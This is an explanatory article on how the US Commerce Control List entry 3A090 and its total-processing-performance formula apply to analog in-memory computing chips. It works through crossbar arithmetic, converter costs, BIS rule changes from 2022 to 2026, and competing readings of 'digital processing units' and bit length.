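# How the US chip export formula applies to analog in-memory computing chips

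## Analog in-memory computing and the US chip export rule

Entry 3A090 on the US Commerce Control List covers advanced computing chips, which companies use to train and run large AI models. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that writes and applies the export rules, sorts chips under this entry mainly by total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's speed multiplied by the length, in bits, of the numbers it works on.

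Analog in-memory computing is an unusual way to build such a chip. A conventional processor moves a neural network's weights (the numbers the network has learned) out of memory and multiplies them as binary numbers. An analog in-memory chip leaves the weights in the memory cells and does the multiplication there. A voltage across a cell drives a current, and the size of the current is the product. This saves much of the energy that digital chips use to move data. But half of the TPP formula, the bit length of the operation, has no obvious value for an analog chip, because a current has no length in bits.

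### The formula and the thresholds

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) introduced the first controls on advanced computing chips in October 2022 with *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022). A year later, it rewrote 3A090 around two paragraphs, .a and .b, in the Federal Register's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), and it has amended the text several times since. Most recently, in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), BIS explained that it controls these chips because computing power on this scale can train and run AI models that support military and intelligence work, such as weapons development and cyber-espionage.

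The full entry as it stood in February 2025 is in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). There the formula is

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation,

summed over all the processing units on the chip. MacTOPS is the peak number of multiply-accumulates (MACs) per second, in trillions. One MAC is the computation D = A × B + C: multiply two numbers and add the product to a running sum. The 2 follows a habit of the industry, whose datasheets count the multiplication and the addition as separate operations. Twice the MacTOPS is therefore usually the figure a datasheet already gives as TOPS, trillions of operations per second (or teraFLOPS, if the numbers are floating-point). For most chips TPP comes down to TOPS times bits.

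The same text defines the bit length of the operation as the largest bit length of any input to the multiplication. A unit that multiplies 8-bit numbers by 4-bit numbers therefore counts as 8. The bit length of the sum does not affect this value.

Texas Instruments (2023) describes a small digital vision processor that can serve as an example of the TPP calculation. Its matrix unit multiplies 32 × 32 blocks of 8-bit integers, performing 1024 MACs per clock cycle. At a billion cycles per second, that is 1.024 trillion MACs per second, or about 2 TOPS. The matrix unit's TPP is therefore 2 × 1.024 × 8, or about 16.4.

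Data-center chips are hundreds of times faster. BIS's own worked example concerns the main threshold, 4800, which a chip can reach in two ways:

- 600 TOPS on 8-bit integers: 2 × 300 × 8 = 4800
- 300 teraFLOPS on 16-bit numbers: 2 × 150 × 16 = 4800

A chip that runs twice as fast on numbers half as long has the same TPP. If a chip handles several bit lengths, its TPP is the highest value any of them gives. The formula uses the chip's theoretical maximum speed, which BIS takes to be the highest figure the manufacturer claims in a manual or brochure. If a chip can also run faster by skipping zeros in a matrix ("sparse" processing), the formula uses its speed on dense matrices.

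The February 2025 thresholds use both TPP and performance density, which is TPP divided by the area in square millimeters of the logic dies with non-planar transistors.

| Paragraph | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a.1 | 4800 or more | any |
| 3A090.a.2 | 1600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b.1 | 2400 or more, under 4800 | 1.6 or more, under 5.92 |
| 3A090.b.2 | 1600 or more | 3.2 or more, under 5.92 |

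In that version, an .a chip needed a license for any destination, while a .b chip needed one only for certain groups of countries, including China. A chip with a TPP under 4800 was exempt from both paragraphs if its maker neither designed nor marketed it for data centers. This exemption is relevant to analog hardware because much of it goes into cameras and other small devices.

BIS amended the rules again on November 19, 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists four main changes, none of them to the formula. However, the amended rules also apply TPP to data centers. An exporter now needs a license for chips that it knows will go to a data center serving companies headquartered in China, or in other countries under a US arms embargo, once the computing power supplied to those companies exceeds a combined TPP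 of 12,000,000. This equals 2500 chips with a TPP of 4800 each. An error in one chip's TPP therefore also affects the data center's total.

### One matrix-vector product, from digital input to digital output

Most of the arithmetic in a neural network is MACs, and most of those are in matrix-vector products. A layer takes a list of inputs, multiplies each by a weight, and adds the results to get one output. It does this for many outputs at once, each with its own weights. With inputs a(i) and weights w(i, j), output j is the sum of a(i) × w(i, j) over all i.

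An analog chip does this in a crossbar array, a grid of memory cells with a wire along each row and column. Each cell sits where a row wire and a column wire cross, and holds one weight. In the most common arrangement, the weight is the cell's conductance, the current it lets through per volt. Conductance is the inverse of resistance and is measured in siemens.

If the input is (3, 1) and the weights are 1 and 3 in the first row and 2 and 2 in the second, the exact outputs are 3 × 1 + 1 × 2 = 5 and 3 × 3 + 1 × 2 = 11.

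In the array, the inputs arrive as binary numbers, and a digital-to-analog converter (DAC) on each row turns them into voltages. At 0.1 volt per unit, the first row gets 0.3 V and the second 0.1 V. Someone has programmed the cells beforehand at 10 microsiemens per unit of weight. Ohm's law then gives the current through each cell as voltage times conductance:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
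| Row 1, at 0.3 V | 10 µS passes 3 µA | 30 µS passes 9 µA |
| Row 2, at 0.1 V | 20 µS passes 2 µA | 20 µS passes 2 µA |
| Foot of the column | 5 µA | 11 µA |

The last line follows from Kirchhoff's current law, which states that the current flowing into a wire must equal the current flowing out. The cells in a column share one wire, so their currents add up without an adder. An analog-to-digital converter (ADC) at the bottom of each column measures the total in steps of 1 µA, giving outputs of 5 and 11 in binary. *Design Space Exploration of In-Memory Computing Implementations for Discrete Fourier Transform* (2026) also describes using Ohm's law for multiplication and Kirchhoff's law for accumulation, with converters at both ends. *Hybrid Analog-Digital Approximate Inverse Preconditioning for Krylov Methods* (2026) includes a scaling factor on each side, which in this example would be 0.1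 volt per unit at the input and one count per microampere at the output.

The 2 × 2 array does four MACs in one step, which datasheets count as eight operations. A larger array does more in the same step. IBM Research has built a chip with 64 arrays of 256 × 256 cells, each of which performs 65,536 MACs per step. Analog chips get their high TOPS figures from this parallelism.

Conductance cannot be negative but weights often are, so designers commonly use two crossbars, one for the positive weights and one for the negative, and subtract the currents, as *Low-Rank-Based Approximate Computation with Memristors* (2025) describes. The wires also have some resistance. In a big array of low-resistance cells, part of the voltage drops across the wires before it reaches the far cells, so the products come out too small. Caselli, Debacker and Boni (2022), in *Memory Devices and A/D Interfaces*, say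 a column of about 1000 cells is convenient for typical image-processing networks, but note that arrays of low-resistance cells are usually smaller because of these voltage drops.

Caselli and colleagues also describe schemes in which every pulse has the same voltage and the input sets how long it lasts. The column then adds up charge, which is current multiplied by time. If every pulse is 0.1 V and lasts 10 nanoseconds per unit of input, the cells in the example move 30 and 20 femtocoulombs in the first column and 90 and 20 in the second. The totals, 50 and 110, are again 5 and 11 in units of ten. This scheme suits a digital chip well because simple digital buffers can pass the pulse along the row, and the DAC no longer has to supply large currents at finely graded voltages.

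The input can also be sent in binary, one digit at a time. *A self-heating electrochemical cell with nine decades of programmable linear resistance* (2025) reports both approaches on a column of three experimental memory devices. The researchers used graded voltages to read the whole dot product as one current in one step, and they also computed it from binary-encoded inputs for comparison. Both approaches give the same mathematical result, but they use quite different hardware at the edge of the array.

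### What the converters cost

The ADC is the resource-intensive part. If a design needs only a one-bit answer, a simple comparator is enough. For longer outputs, Caselli and colleagues describe three kinds of converter in common use. A flash converter (unrelated to flash memory) compares the signal with every possible level at once, which takes 2ⁿ − 1 reference levels for n bits, or 15 for 4 bits and 255 for 8. A successive-approximation converter does a binary search, halving the range at each step, but its bank of capacitors also grows exponentially with the number of bits. An integrating converter moves the signal up or down one small step at a time until it reaches a reference. It stays small but is slow when the signal starts far from that reference.

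Several columns can take turns using one converter, but with a few tens of columns, the converter must take more than a billion samples a second to keep up with the array. Ulmann, Bournez and colleagues (2026), in *Analog and hybrid computing in the 21st century*, use "ADC wall" for the point at which conversion takes more energy and area than the analog computation. Designers therefore have a strong reason to use no more output bits than the analog result can support. According to Ulmann and colleagues, the number of bits it can support depends on how precisely the cells hold their conductances, the resolution of the input DACs and how many rows are active at once, so a modest ADC is enough. Caselli and colleagues likewise set the ADC's smallest step based on the rounding error that the limited bits of the inputs and weights already cause.

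### The memory cells

Four kinds of cell matter for the chips that companies and laboratories have built.

A flash cell is a transistor with an insulated floating gate that traps electrons. The amount of trapped charge sets how much current the transistor passes at a given voltage, so one cell can store a weight at one of many fine levels and keep it without power. The US company Mythic uses flash in its analog processors.

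Phase-change memory uses a material that conducts well when crystalline and poorly when amorphous. An electrical pulse shifts the balance between the two states, and IBM Research treats the result as a continuum of values rather than a 0 or a 1.

A resistive memory (RRAM) cell has a thin insulating layer between two metal electrodes. Applying a voltage grows a conducting filament through the layer, and reversing the voltage breaks it. The cells are small and can in principle hold several bits each, but Caselli and colleagues judged in 2022 that the intermediate states were still too variable and unreliable.

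Static random-access memory (SRAM) is the ordinary fast memory on a digital processor, and each cell holds one bit. In the capacitor version, which the US company EnCharge AI uses, a small circuit multiplies the stored bit by an input bit and charges a capacitor if the product is 1. Connecting the capacitors in a column then averages their charge. If three of four equal capacitors are full, the shared wire settles at three quarters of the full voltage, which an ADC reads as a count of three. Only the summing is analog, since each multiplication is binary and exact.

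Digital in-memory computing chips have a similar layout, but they compute with logic gates and adders next to the memory cells instead of with analog signals. They work in ones and zeros throughout, so they need no DAC or ADC for the arithmetic and give the same result every time. Because they have a definite word width, the TPP formula applies to them as easily as to a graphics processor.

### Where the bits are

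The multiplier in the Texas Instruments chip takes 8-bit integers because it has wires and gates for eight bits. Anyone with the circuit diagram can read off the bit length. The multiplier computes 3 × 3 as 9 on every copy of the chip, and the result doesn't change over time.

The bit length is harder to determine for the 2 × 2 array. The inputs and weights both ranged from 0 to 3, so each takes two bits, but a column total can reach 18, so the ADC needs five. Built chips and published designs also mix bit lengths. Caselli and colleagues consider a case with 8-bit inputs, 2-bit weights and 1024 rows, while IBM Research gives its chip's speed for 8-bit inputs and outputs, with weights stored as continuous conductances.

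The array between the converters is also noisy. Ulmann and colleagues list variation from device to device, drift in resistance over time and electrical noise among the main obstacles to using these arrays. If the conductance of the 30 µS cell drifts to 28 µS, for example, the cell passes 8.4 µA instead of 9 µA, the second column carries 10.4 µA, and the ADC outputs 10. The answer is wrong by one, even though the converters' bit widths haven't changed.

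The choice of bit length can decide whether a chip needs a license. A hypothetical analog data center chip that performs 600 trillion operations per second has a TPP of 4800 at 8 bits, which places it in 3A090.a under the February 2025 thresholds regardless of its area. At 4 bits its TPP is 2400, and the outcome depends on its performance density. At 2 bits its TPP is 1200, below every threshold in the table. The formula uses the bit length of the longest input to the multiplication, and in a resistive crossbar those inputs are a voltage and a conductance.

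## Whether the rule counts analog units

In the first version of 3A090, from October 2022, BIS treated every analog operation, such as multiplying a voltage by a conductance, as 8 bits long. A year later it deleted that provision and rewrote the entry to cover chips with "one or more digital processing units". Whether an analog array still adds to a chip's TPP depends on the meaning of that phrase, which BIS did not define.

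### October 2022: 8 bits for every analog operation

The original entry appeared in October 2022 in volume 87 of the Federal Register, at page 62186 (87 FR 62186). TPP did not exist yet. BIS multiplied a chip's TOPS by the bit length of its operations, and a chip could reach the limit of 4800 in four ways:

- a.1: digital processors that execute machine instructions, at TOPS times bit length
- a.2: other digital "primitive computational units", at TOPS times bit length
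- a.3: "analog, multi-value, or multi-level" primitive computational units, at TOPS times 8
- a.4: any combination of these whose scores add up to 4800

Multi-value and multi-level units use more than the two levels of binary logic. For example, some flash cells can hold any of sixteen amounts of charge.

Because of the fixed 8, nobody had to work out how precise an analog chip was. The hypothetical 600 TOPS chip scored 4800 under a.3 at any precision, whereas its TPP under the later formula could be 4800, 2400 or 1200. a.3 was stricter for imprecise analog chips than for digital chips with 4-bit inputs and outputs, which needed 1200 TOPS to reach the same limit. It was more lenient for very precise analog chips than for 16-bit digital hardware, which reached the limit at 300 TOPS.

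Under BIS's definition, a primitive computational unit takes one or more inputs, holds zero or more adjustable weights and produces one or more outputs. Each input, weight or output can be an analog signal level or a digital number. BIS's examples include ordinary MAC units, analog multipliers, spiking units, devices that compute with light, memristors (a common name for resistive memory cells) and units with "analog or multi-level nonvolatile weights". The last description fits flash and phase-change arrays, which hold their weights without power.

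Under the definition, BIS counted 2N − 1 operations whenever a unit updated an output from N inputs. In the 2 × 2 array, the first column computes 3 × 1 + 1 × 2, which takes two multiplications and one addition, or 2 × 2 − 1 = 3 operations. The datasheet figure would be four, because it includes adding the first product to a sum of zero. This one-operation difference hardly matters in a long column.

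However, BIS also wrote that each adjustable weight counts as an input. Taken literally, this raises N in the first column from two to four and the count to seven.

| Column | Datasheet count | 2N − 1, signals only | 2N − 1, signals and weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 rows | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| 256 rows | 512 | 511 | 1023 |

Under the literal count, an analog chip with long columns would have reached the limit at a datasheet figure of about 300 TOPS, not 600. BIS probably didn't intend this, because a column with 256 rows does not perform 1023 multiplications and additions, and BIS told exporters elsewhere in the notes to assume the highest TOPS figure the manufacturer claims. But the two instructions produce different results for the same chip.

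The 2022 entry covered a chip only if it had a high score and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more, counting both directions and excluding traffic with volatile memory (the kind that loses its contents without power). Processors that work in large groups need such fast links. An analog chip that holds a whole neural network in its arrays and sends out only the answer has little use for them, so clause a.3 might not cover even a very fast analog chip.

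A chip that met both conditions needed a license for China, and BIS reviewed most applications under a presumption of denial. BIS also controlled computers containing such chips under entry 4A090, and specified in a note that "computers" in that entry includes analog and hybrid ones. Analog hardware could therefore clearly fall under the control in October 2022.

### October 2023: "digital processing units"

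The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2023) replaced all four clauses with the present paragraphs .a and .b. Both paragraphs begin by requiring that the integrated circuit have "one or more digital processing units". BIS also removed the fixed value of 8 for analog units, the primitive computational unit and its list of examples, and the 2N − 1 count, and it dropped the 600 gigabyte condition from 3A090.

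The effect of this rewrite on an analog chip depends on whether its arrays count. Suppose the 600 TOPS chip has slow links to other chips, which kept it outside 3A090 in October 2022. Under the October 2023 text, if its arrays count and the right bit length is 8, it has a TPP of 4800 and falls under 3A090.a no matter how slow the links are. If its arrays don't count, its TPP comes only from its digital circuits and may be close to zero.

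BIS explained at some length why it rewrote the entry, and analog hardware has no part in the explanation. The October 2022 rule had drawn 43 comments, which BIS sorted into 78 topics. Six of the topics concern 3A090:

- how the entry relates to an older control on computers
- whether "bit-manipulation operations" takes in any kind of data processing
- how to measure the rate of data transfer
- how to rate programmable chips, which have no calculating ability of their own
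- which performance parameters go into the calculation
- what an "operation" is, since the industry has no consistent definition

BIS agreed that the TOPS calculation was ambiguous. With its Information Systems Technical Advisory Committee, it considered compiling a practitioner's guide but decided to simplify the text instead, which led to the present formula. The formula always counts a MAC as two operations, so the problem with 2N − 1 no longer arises.

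BIS's other stated aim was to control more chips. It had learned that some chips below the 2022 limits were nearly as good for training AI models as the chips it controlled, and it added performance density so that buyers could not get around the rule with a larger number of smaller chips. When BIS described the new paragraphs in its explanation, it again used the words "digital processing units" without comment.

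So BIS may have dropped the analog clause by accident while tidying the text, or it may have released analog chips on purpose. A deliberate release would fit its stated aim of controlling the chips of concern "more precisely", since its concern was the training of large models and much analog hardware runs already trained networks in small devices. But an accident seems more likely, because BIS presented the rule as an expansion, and when it exempted chips not designed or marketed for data centers, it gave the exemption its own note and explained the purpose.

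The silence of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) is weak evidence either way, because its explanation of the rule contains at least one mistake. In reply to the comment about data transfer rates, BIS wrote that it was keeping the data transfer rate condition in 3A090, but the new text has no such condition.

### The lower-tier entry, 3A991.p

A data transfer condition does survive in 3A991.p, an entry for less powerful chips that BIS created in October 2022 together with 3A090. It covers integrated circuits "n.e.s." (not elsewhere specified) that have either of two features:

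- a processing performance of 8 TOPS or more
- data transfer of 150 gigabytes per second or more with chips other than volatile memory

This entry has no bit length, and its condition for processing performance does not contain the word "digital". BIS again gave in-memory processors as an example.

In the October 2022 version, TOPS under 3A991.p included integer, floating-point and bitwise operations. In October 2023, BIS aligned the entry with the new formula, so TOPS is now twice the MacTOPS, summed over all processing units on the chip. The threshold of 8 TOPS is therefore 4 trillion MACs per second. A crossbar column performs MACs just as a digital multiplier does, and an exporter doesn't need to know how precise the result is.

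Analog chips can reach this threshold even when their arrays run slowly. A chip with 64 arrays of 256 × 256 cells, the layout that IBM Research has used, performs about 4.2 million MACs when every array takes one step. It passes 8 TOPS if the arrays take a step about once every microsecond. The Texas Instruments matrix unit runs at a billion cycles per second but falls well short of the threshold.

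An analog chip that falls outside 3A090 may therefore still be in 3A991.p, which restricts exports much less. BIS controls 3A991.p for anti-terrorism reasons only, and in the October 2022 rule it named Iran, Syria and North Korea as the destinations that need a license on those grounds. In October 2023 it also made these chips eligible for a license exception for consumer communication devices. For a company that wants to sell to a data center in China, whether its chip is in 3A090 matters far more than whether it is in 3A991.p.

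### Amendments up to November 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has revised 3A090 repeatedly since October 2023. In January 2025 it added a note under which certain advanced chips from contract manufacturers are presumed to be in 3A090.a, and in February it corrected the entry's license requirements. In April 2026 it moved a date in that note from April 13 to December 31, 2026, to give chip designers more time to apply for approved status (Bureau of Industry and Security 2026).

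These amendments changed the numbering of the notes, which can mislead readers of older commentary. In October 2023, "Note 1 to 3A090" was the list of example chips, including in-memory processors. In 2026, Note 1 to 3A090.a contains the criteria for authorized chip designers. The definition of TPP was in Technical Note 1 in October 2023 and had moved to Technical Note 2 by the January rule in the Federal Register (2026).

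The interim final rule of November 19, 2026, is about where chips go and who uses them. In its summary, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) lists the control on data centers, a license requirement for five more countries, tighter presumptions for contract manufacturers and the repeal of the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme from January 2025 that BIS never enforced. Morrison Foerster gives the same list. The BIS press release for the rule, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), covers only remote access.

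None of these accounts mentions a change to the word "digital", so the October 2023 question is probably still open. This evidence is indirect, because the November rule amends part 774 of the export regulations, which contains the Commerce Control List, and a summary can easily leave out a small edit to a technical note. A company classifying an analog chip now should check the current wording of 3A090 before relying on any argument about the 2023 text.

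The rule did change the set of destinations. BIS has withdrawn the worldwide license requirement that applied to .a chips in the February 2025 version. The requirement again covers groups of listed countries, including China, and BIS has added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand to those groups. Buyers in these five countries are exempt if they have a US headquarters or a US parent company and the exporter files the required reports. Whether an analog chip maker needs a license to sell to a local firm in Singapore may therefore depend on whether analog arrays count. Whether the new data center control applies may also depend on this, because it covers chips in 3A090 and related entries but not chips in 3A991.p.

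### Three ways to read the entry

The October 2023 entry does not define a digital processing unit. BIS puts quotation marks around the terms it defines there, such as 'total processing performance' and 'performance density', but not around this phrase. The phrase could therefore have a digital-only reading, a whole-chip reading or a converter reading.

If the rule counts only digital units, analog arrays add nothing to a chip's TPP. A chip with a very fast analog array and a modest digital processor would have the TPP of the digital processor alone.

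The history of the text supports this reading. In October 2022 BIS distinguished "digital" units in a.1 and a.2 from "analog, multi-value, or multi-level" units in a.3. It then kept the word "digital" and deleted the others. Lawyers generally assume that a regulator who deletes words means to change something, and the obvious change here is that analog units no longer count. The formula also supports this reading. It requires a bit length, and in 2022 BIS had to supply one for analog units. If BIS had wanted to keep counting them in 2023, it would have had good reason to keep that value.

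The entry's grammar also suggests, though less strongly than it first appears, that the digital units themselves must reach the TPP threshold. The entry covers circuits with digital processing units "having" a TPP of 4800 or more. But BIS defines TPP as a total for the chip, so a single unit cannot have one in the full sense, and performance density depends on the area of the dies. In the note on data centers, BIS refers to integrated circuits, not units, that have a TPP of 4800 or more.

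Under the whole-chip reading, once a chip has at least one digital processing unit, the exporter adds up the TPP of every processing unit on it, including the analog ones. This reading follows the wording of the definition, in which BIS wrote that TPP is "aggregated over all processing units on the integrated circuit". BIS repeated the instruction in a separate note, and neither passage contains the word "digital". BIS had also added analog and digital scores together in October 2022, under clause a.4.

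In 3A090, "all processing units" may just be short for the digital ones, which the entry has already introduced, but 3A991.p offers some evidence against that reading. BIS used the same phrase there, in the same rule, and it cannot be short for "digital processing units" in that entry because that phrase never occurs in it. If the words mean the same thing in both entries, analog units also belong in the total under 3A090. The comparison isn't decisive, since the performance condition in 3A991.p didn't include the word "digital" even in 2022, and BIS may have copied the definition from one entry to the other without considering analog chips.

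A more serious difficulty is that the whole-chip reading would treat two chips with identical analog arrays differently if one had a small digital processor on board and the other left that work to a separate chip. The first would count in full and the second not at all, and it is hard to see what this difference has to do with national security.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has defended a similar approach for computers. A commenter complained that a single 3A090 chip would bring a civilian product under 4A090, and BIS replied that people could otherwise get around the control by building controlled chips into larger products. But that chip is over the limit on its own, while the digital unit that brings a whole analog chip under the rule might do almost no computing.

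Under the converter reading, an array and its converters together form a digital processing unit, which counts even if the chip has no other processor. With DACs at its inputs and ADCs at its outputs, the array takes in and returns binary numbers, and software can use it much like a digital multiplier. This reading also provides a bit length for the formula, that of the numbers that go into the DACs.

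The 2022 text fits poorly with the converter reading, because BIS then sorted units by what happens inside them. A unit with analog nonvolatile weights was an analog unit, whether or not it had converters. Digital systems can use an analog array only through converters, so if converters had made a unit digital, clause a.3 would have covered very little. A defender of the converter reading could answer that the unit of 2022 was a single multiplier or artificial neuron, while the undefined "processing unit" of 2023 may be a larger block. The entry doesn't exclude that possibility.

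The answer also depends on the kind of array. In a capacitor array, only the summing is analog. The October 2023 formula is based on the inputs to the multiplication, and in a capacitor array those are single bits, so one can fairly call the array digital. That is much harder to argue for a flash or phase-change array, where the multiplication itself is analog, performed by the current through a cell.

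The readings give different results for only some designs:

| Chip | Digital-only reading | Whole-chip reading | Converter reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital in-memory computing chip | All of it counts | All of it counts | All of it counts |
| Analog arrays with converters, plus a digital processor | Only the digital processor counts | All of it counts | All of it counts |
| Analog arrays with converters, no digital processor | Nothing counts | Nothing counts | The arrays count |
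| Analog arrays with analog inputs and outputs, no digital processor | Nothing counts | Nothing counts | Nothing counts |

BIS's list of example chips for 3A090 is weak evidence that the rule counts analog units. The list still included "in-memory processors" in October 2023, but digital in-memory computing chips exist, so the term would apply to some chips even if no analog chip were in the entry. BIS also carried over the same ten kinds of chip from 2022, so it may not have reconsidered any of them. And a chip isn't in 3A090 just because its kind is listed. Graphics processors are listed too, and those below the thresholds are outside the entry.

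Of the three, the whole-chip reading stays closest to the wording of the definition. The digital-only reading better explains why the definition includes the word "digital" and why BIS no longer supplies a bit length for analog units. The converter reading is plausible for capacitor arrays but strained for other analog arrays. A careful lawyer could argue for the digital-only reading on behalf of a chip maker, but the maker would take a risk by relying on it. A company that counts its analog arrays when it doesn't have to will have applied for an unnecessary license or lost a sale, while one that wrongly leaves them out may have exported a controlled chip without a license. A cautious exporter will therefore count them, and will then have to decide how many bits to multiply by, since BIS no longer sets the number at 8.

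## The bit length of an analog multiplication

If an exporter counts the analog arrays, the formula requires their speed and bit length. Speed is fairly easy to calculate because the maker knows how many MACs an array performs per step and how long a step takes. But the bit length depends on what counts as an input to the multiplication and how many levels of that input the chip distinguishes.

### Inputs, outputs and the ADC

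In October 2022, BIS defined the bit length of an operation as the highest bit length of any input or output. Since October 2023, BIS has counted only the inputs to the multiplication.

The two definitions can give a digital chip very different scores. The product of two 8-bit numbers can be as large as 255 × 255 = 65,025, which takes 16 bits. Read literally, the 2022 definition therefore counted an 8-bit multiplier as a 16-bit unit, and a chip full of them would have scored 4800 at 300 TOPS. Under the later definition, such a chip needs 600 TOPS to reach that score. Analog units avoided this problem in 2022 because BIS assigned them a fixed bit length of 8.

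The later formula's computation is D = A × B + C, in which only A and B are inputs to the multiplication. In a crossbar, A is the signal on the row wire and B is the conductance of the cell. C is the current that the other cells add to the column, and D is the column's total current. The ADC measures D, so its resolution doesn't enter the formula. An array with 4-bit inputs and 4-bit weights has a bit length of 4 whether its ADC has 4 bits or 12. An array with 8-bit inputs has a bit length of at least 8 even if a comparator reduces each output to a single bit.

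The formula also measures the length of a number's code rather than the number's precision. The worked example from the Bureau of Industry and Security rates 300 teraFLOPS at 16 bits without specifying which 16-bit format the chip uses. One common format uses 10 bits for the fraction and another uses 7, so the first is about eight times as precise, but both count as 16 bits. The closest equivalent in an analog chip is its nominal precision, the number of bits in which it encodes its inputs and weights, regardless of how noise later affects them.

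### The input signal

The input to an array is usually an activation, a value that one layer of the network passes to the next. It normally starts as a digital number. If a DAC turns an 8-bit code into one of 256 voltages, the bit length of the input is 8. The maker would state this length on the datasheet, and anyone with the circuit diagram could check it.

A chip can store an activation in more bits than it sends to the DAC. Suppose it stores activations in 8 bits but drops the lowest two before a 6-bit DAC. The cells then receive only 64 different voltages, so 6 bits fits the phrase "inputs to the multiply operation" better than 8.

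Encoding inputs as pulse durations, which Caselli and colleagues call pulse-width encoding, works in much the same way. When a digital circuit sets the length of a pulse from an 8-bit number, the input has 8 bits. But longer codes take more time. At one nanosecond per unit, the largest 8-bit value takes 255 nanoseconds and the largest 4-bit value takes 15, so an array that can work either way is up to 17 times as fast at 4 bits. If its weights have no more than 4 bits, its TPP is 8.5 times as high at 4 bits as at 8. Since the highest TPP counts, this chip would be rated at 4 bits. If each step also includes, say, 100 nanoseconds for the ADC's conversion, the steps take 355 and 115 nanoseconds, and the 4-bit TPP is only about 1.5 times as high.

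A chip can also send a value as a train of identical pulses, up to 255 of them for an 8-bit number. A maker might argue that each pulse is either present or absent, so the input has only one bit. But each pulse would then be a multiplication of its own. The bit length would fall by a factor of 8 while the MAC rate rose by a factor of 255, leaving the chip with a TPP about 32 times as high. It is much better for the maker to use the 8 bits of the number that sets the pulse count. (With binary inputs sent one digit at a time, the two changes roughly cancel out.)

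### The weight

An SRAM cell holds one bit, so its bit length is 1. In one design that Caselli and colleagues describe, the stored bit switches a fixed current on or off, and the input pulse determines how long the current flows. With an 8-bit pulse, the bit length of the multiplication is 8. They also describe a design that spreads a 4-bit weight over four neighboring columns and combines the results with capacitors before conversion. One could count that weight as 1 bit or 4, but the choice doesn't change the bit length of the multiplication if the inputs have 4 bits or more.

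The bit length of a conductance is harder to determine because the cell contains no digital word. To program the cell, a circuit typically applies a pulse, reads the cell, compares the result with a digital target, and repeats until the two are close enough. The target's length is a poor guide to the cell's bit length. Training software might supply the target as a 32-bit floating-point number, but that would not make the cell a 32-bit input.

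The number of levels to which the maker programs the cells is a better guide. If the levels run from 0 to 30 microsiemens in steps of 2, there are 16 of them, which a 4-bit word can represent. BIS doesn't say what to do when the number of levels isn't a power of two. Ten levels correspond to about 3.3 bits, but digital words have whole numbers of bits, so the natural answer is 4. Chips can represent negative weights by subtracting one cell's value from another's. If each cell has 16 levels, the pair gives 31 values from −15 to 15, which take a 5-bit word. An exporter could treat the pair as one 5-bit weight or as two 4-bit weights.

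The number of levels depends partly on the programming routine. If the routine can set each cell to within 0.1 microsiemens, the levels can be 0.2 microsiemens apart. The same range then holds 151 levels, which takes 8 bits. A maker could therefore raise the bit length of the weights with a software update after the chip has left the country. A careful exporter would use the finest spacing that the maker supports, since the highest TPP counts here too.

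Some memories come much closer to continuous weights. USC Viterbi's *New Chip Design to Enable Arbitrarily High Precision with Analog Memories* (2024) reports 11 bits, or 2048 levels, per device for a chip from TetraMem, a startup that makes AI chips with memristors. The figure comes from Yang, a researcher who co-founded the company, who calls it the highest of any known type of memory. If the weight's bit length is 11, a chip with 8-bit inputs reaches a TPP of 4800 at about 436 TOPS instead of 600. Yang also says designers can make the precision as high as they need by using more memristors for each number.

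Companies have reason to advertise such figures but leave them out of an export classification. BIS's instruction to use the manufacturer's highest claim covers speed, not bit length. An 11-bit claim in a brochure therefore doesn't settle which bit length to use in the formula, though it would be awkward for a maker that had classified the same chip at 4 bits.

Caselli and colleagues also cover a memory made from indium-gallium-zinc-oxide transistors, which stores each weight as an analog voltage. The chip must refresh the voltage after tens of seconds. If it does so from a digital copy of the weight, the bit length of that copy limits the number of levels in use. Flash and phase-change cells need no refresh, so a chip that uses them may hold no digital copy.

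The weights affect the bit length of the multiplication only when they have more bits than the activations, and on many chips they don't. With 8-bit activations, the bit length is 8 whether the weights have 4, 16 or 256 levels. An exporter who believes that a continuous conductance has no bit length also ends up with 8.

This is convenient, but it says little about the quality of the answer. Caselli and colleagues estimate the rounding error in a column's output when inputs and weights are spread evenly between 0 and 1. With N rows, Ba bits per input and Bw bits per weight, and the output scaled to the same range, the variance of the error (its average squared size) is about

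(2^(−2Ba) + 2^(−2Bw)) / 36N.

With 8-bit inputs and 4-bit weights, the weight term is 256 times as large as the input term, so nearly all the rounding error comes from the weights. The export formula takes its bit length from the inputs, for digital chips as well as analog ones.

### A worked example

A 256 × 256 array might have 8-bit inputs, weights programmed to 16 levels (4 bits) and an 8-bit ADC on every column. If a step takes 100 nanoseconds, the array performs about 0.655 trillion MACs per second. Its TPP is 2 × 0.655 × 8, or about 10.5, if the bit length is taken from the inputs, and half that if it is taken from the weights. A chip with 500 of these arrays runs at about 655 TOPS.

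The table gives the bit length and TPP for this chip and for two variants with the same speed and ADC. The row for the 2022 digital definition uses the ADC code as the output and does not adjust for the slightly different way BIS counted operations at the time.

| Basis for the bit length | 8-bit inputs, 16 levels | 4-bit inputs, 16 levels | 4-bit inputs, 2048 levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input code | 8 bits: 5243 | 4 bits: 2621 | 4 bits: 2621 |
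| Weight levels | 4 bits: 2621 | 4 bits: 2621 | 11 bits: 7209 |
| Larger of the two (definition since 2023) | 8 bits: 5243 | 4 bits: 2621 | 11 bits: 7209 |
| Inputs and ADC (2022 digital definition) | 8 bits: 5243 | 8 bits: 5243 | 11 bits: 7209 |
| Fixed 8 (2022 analog clause) | 5243 | 5243 | 5243 |

The present definition and the old fixed value of 8 give the same result for the original chip. An exporter could get 2621 only by ignoring the input code, which the text doesn't allow. The fixed value overstates the second chip's result by a factor of two and understates the third's.

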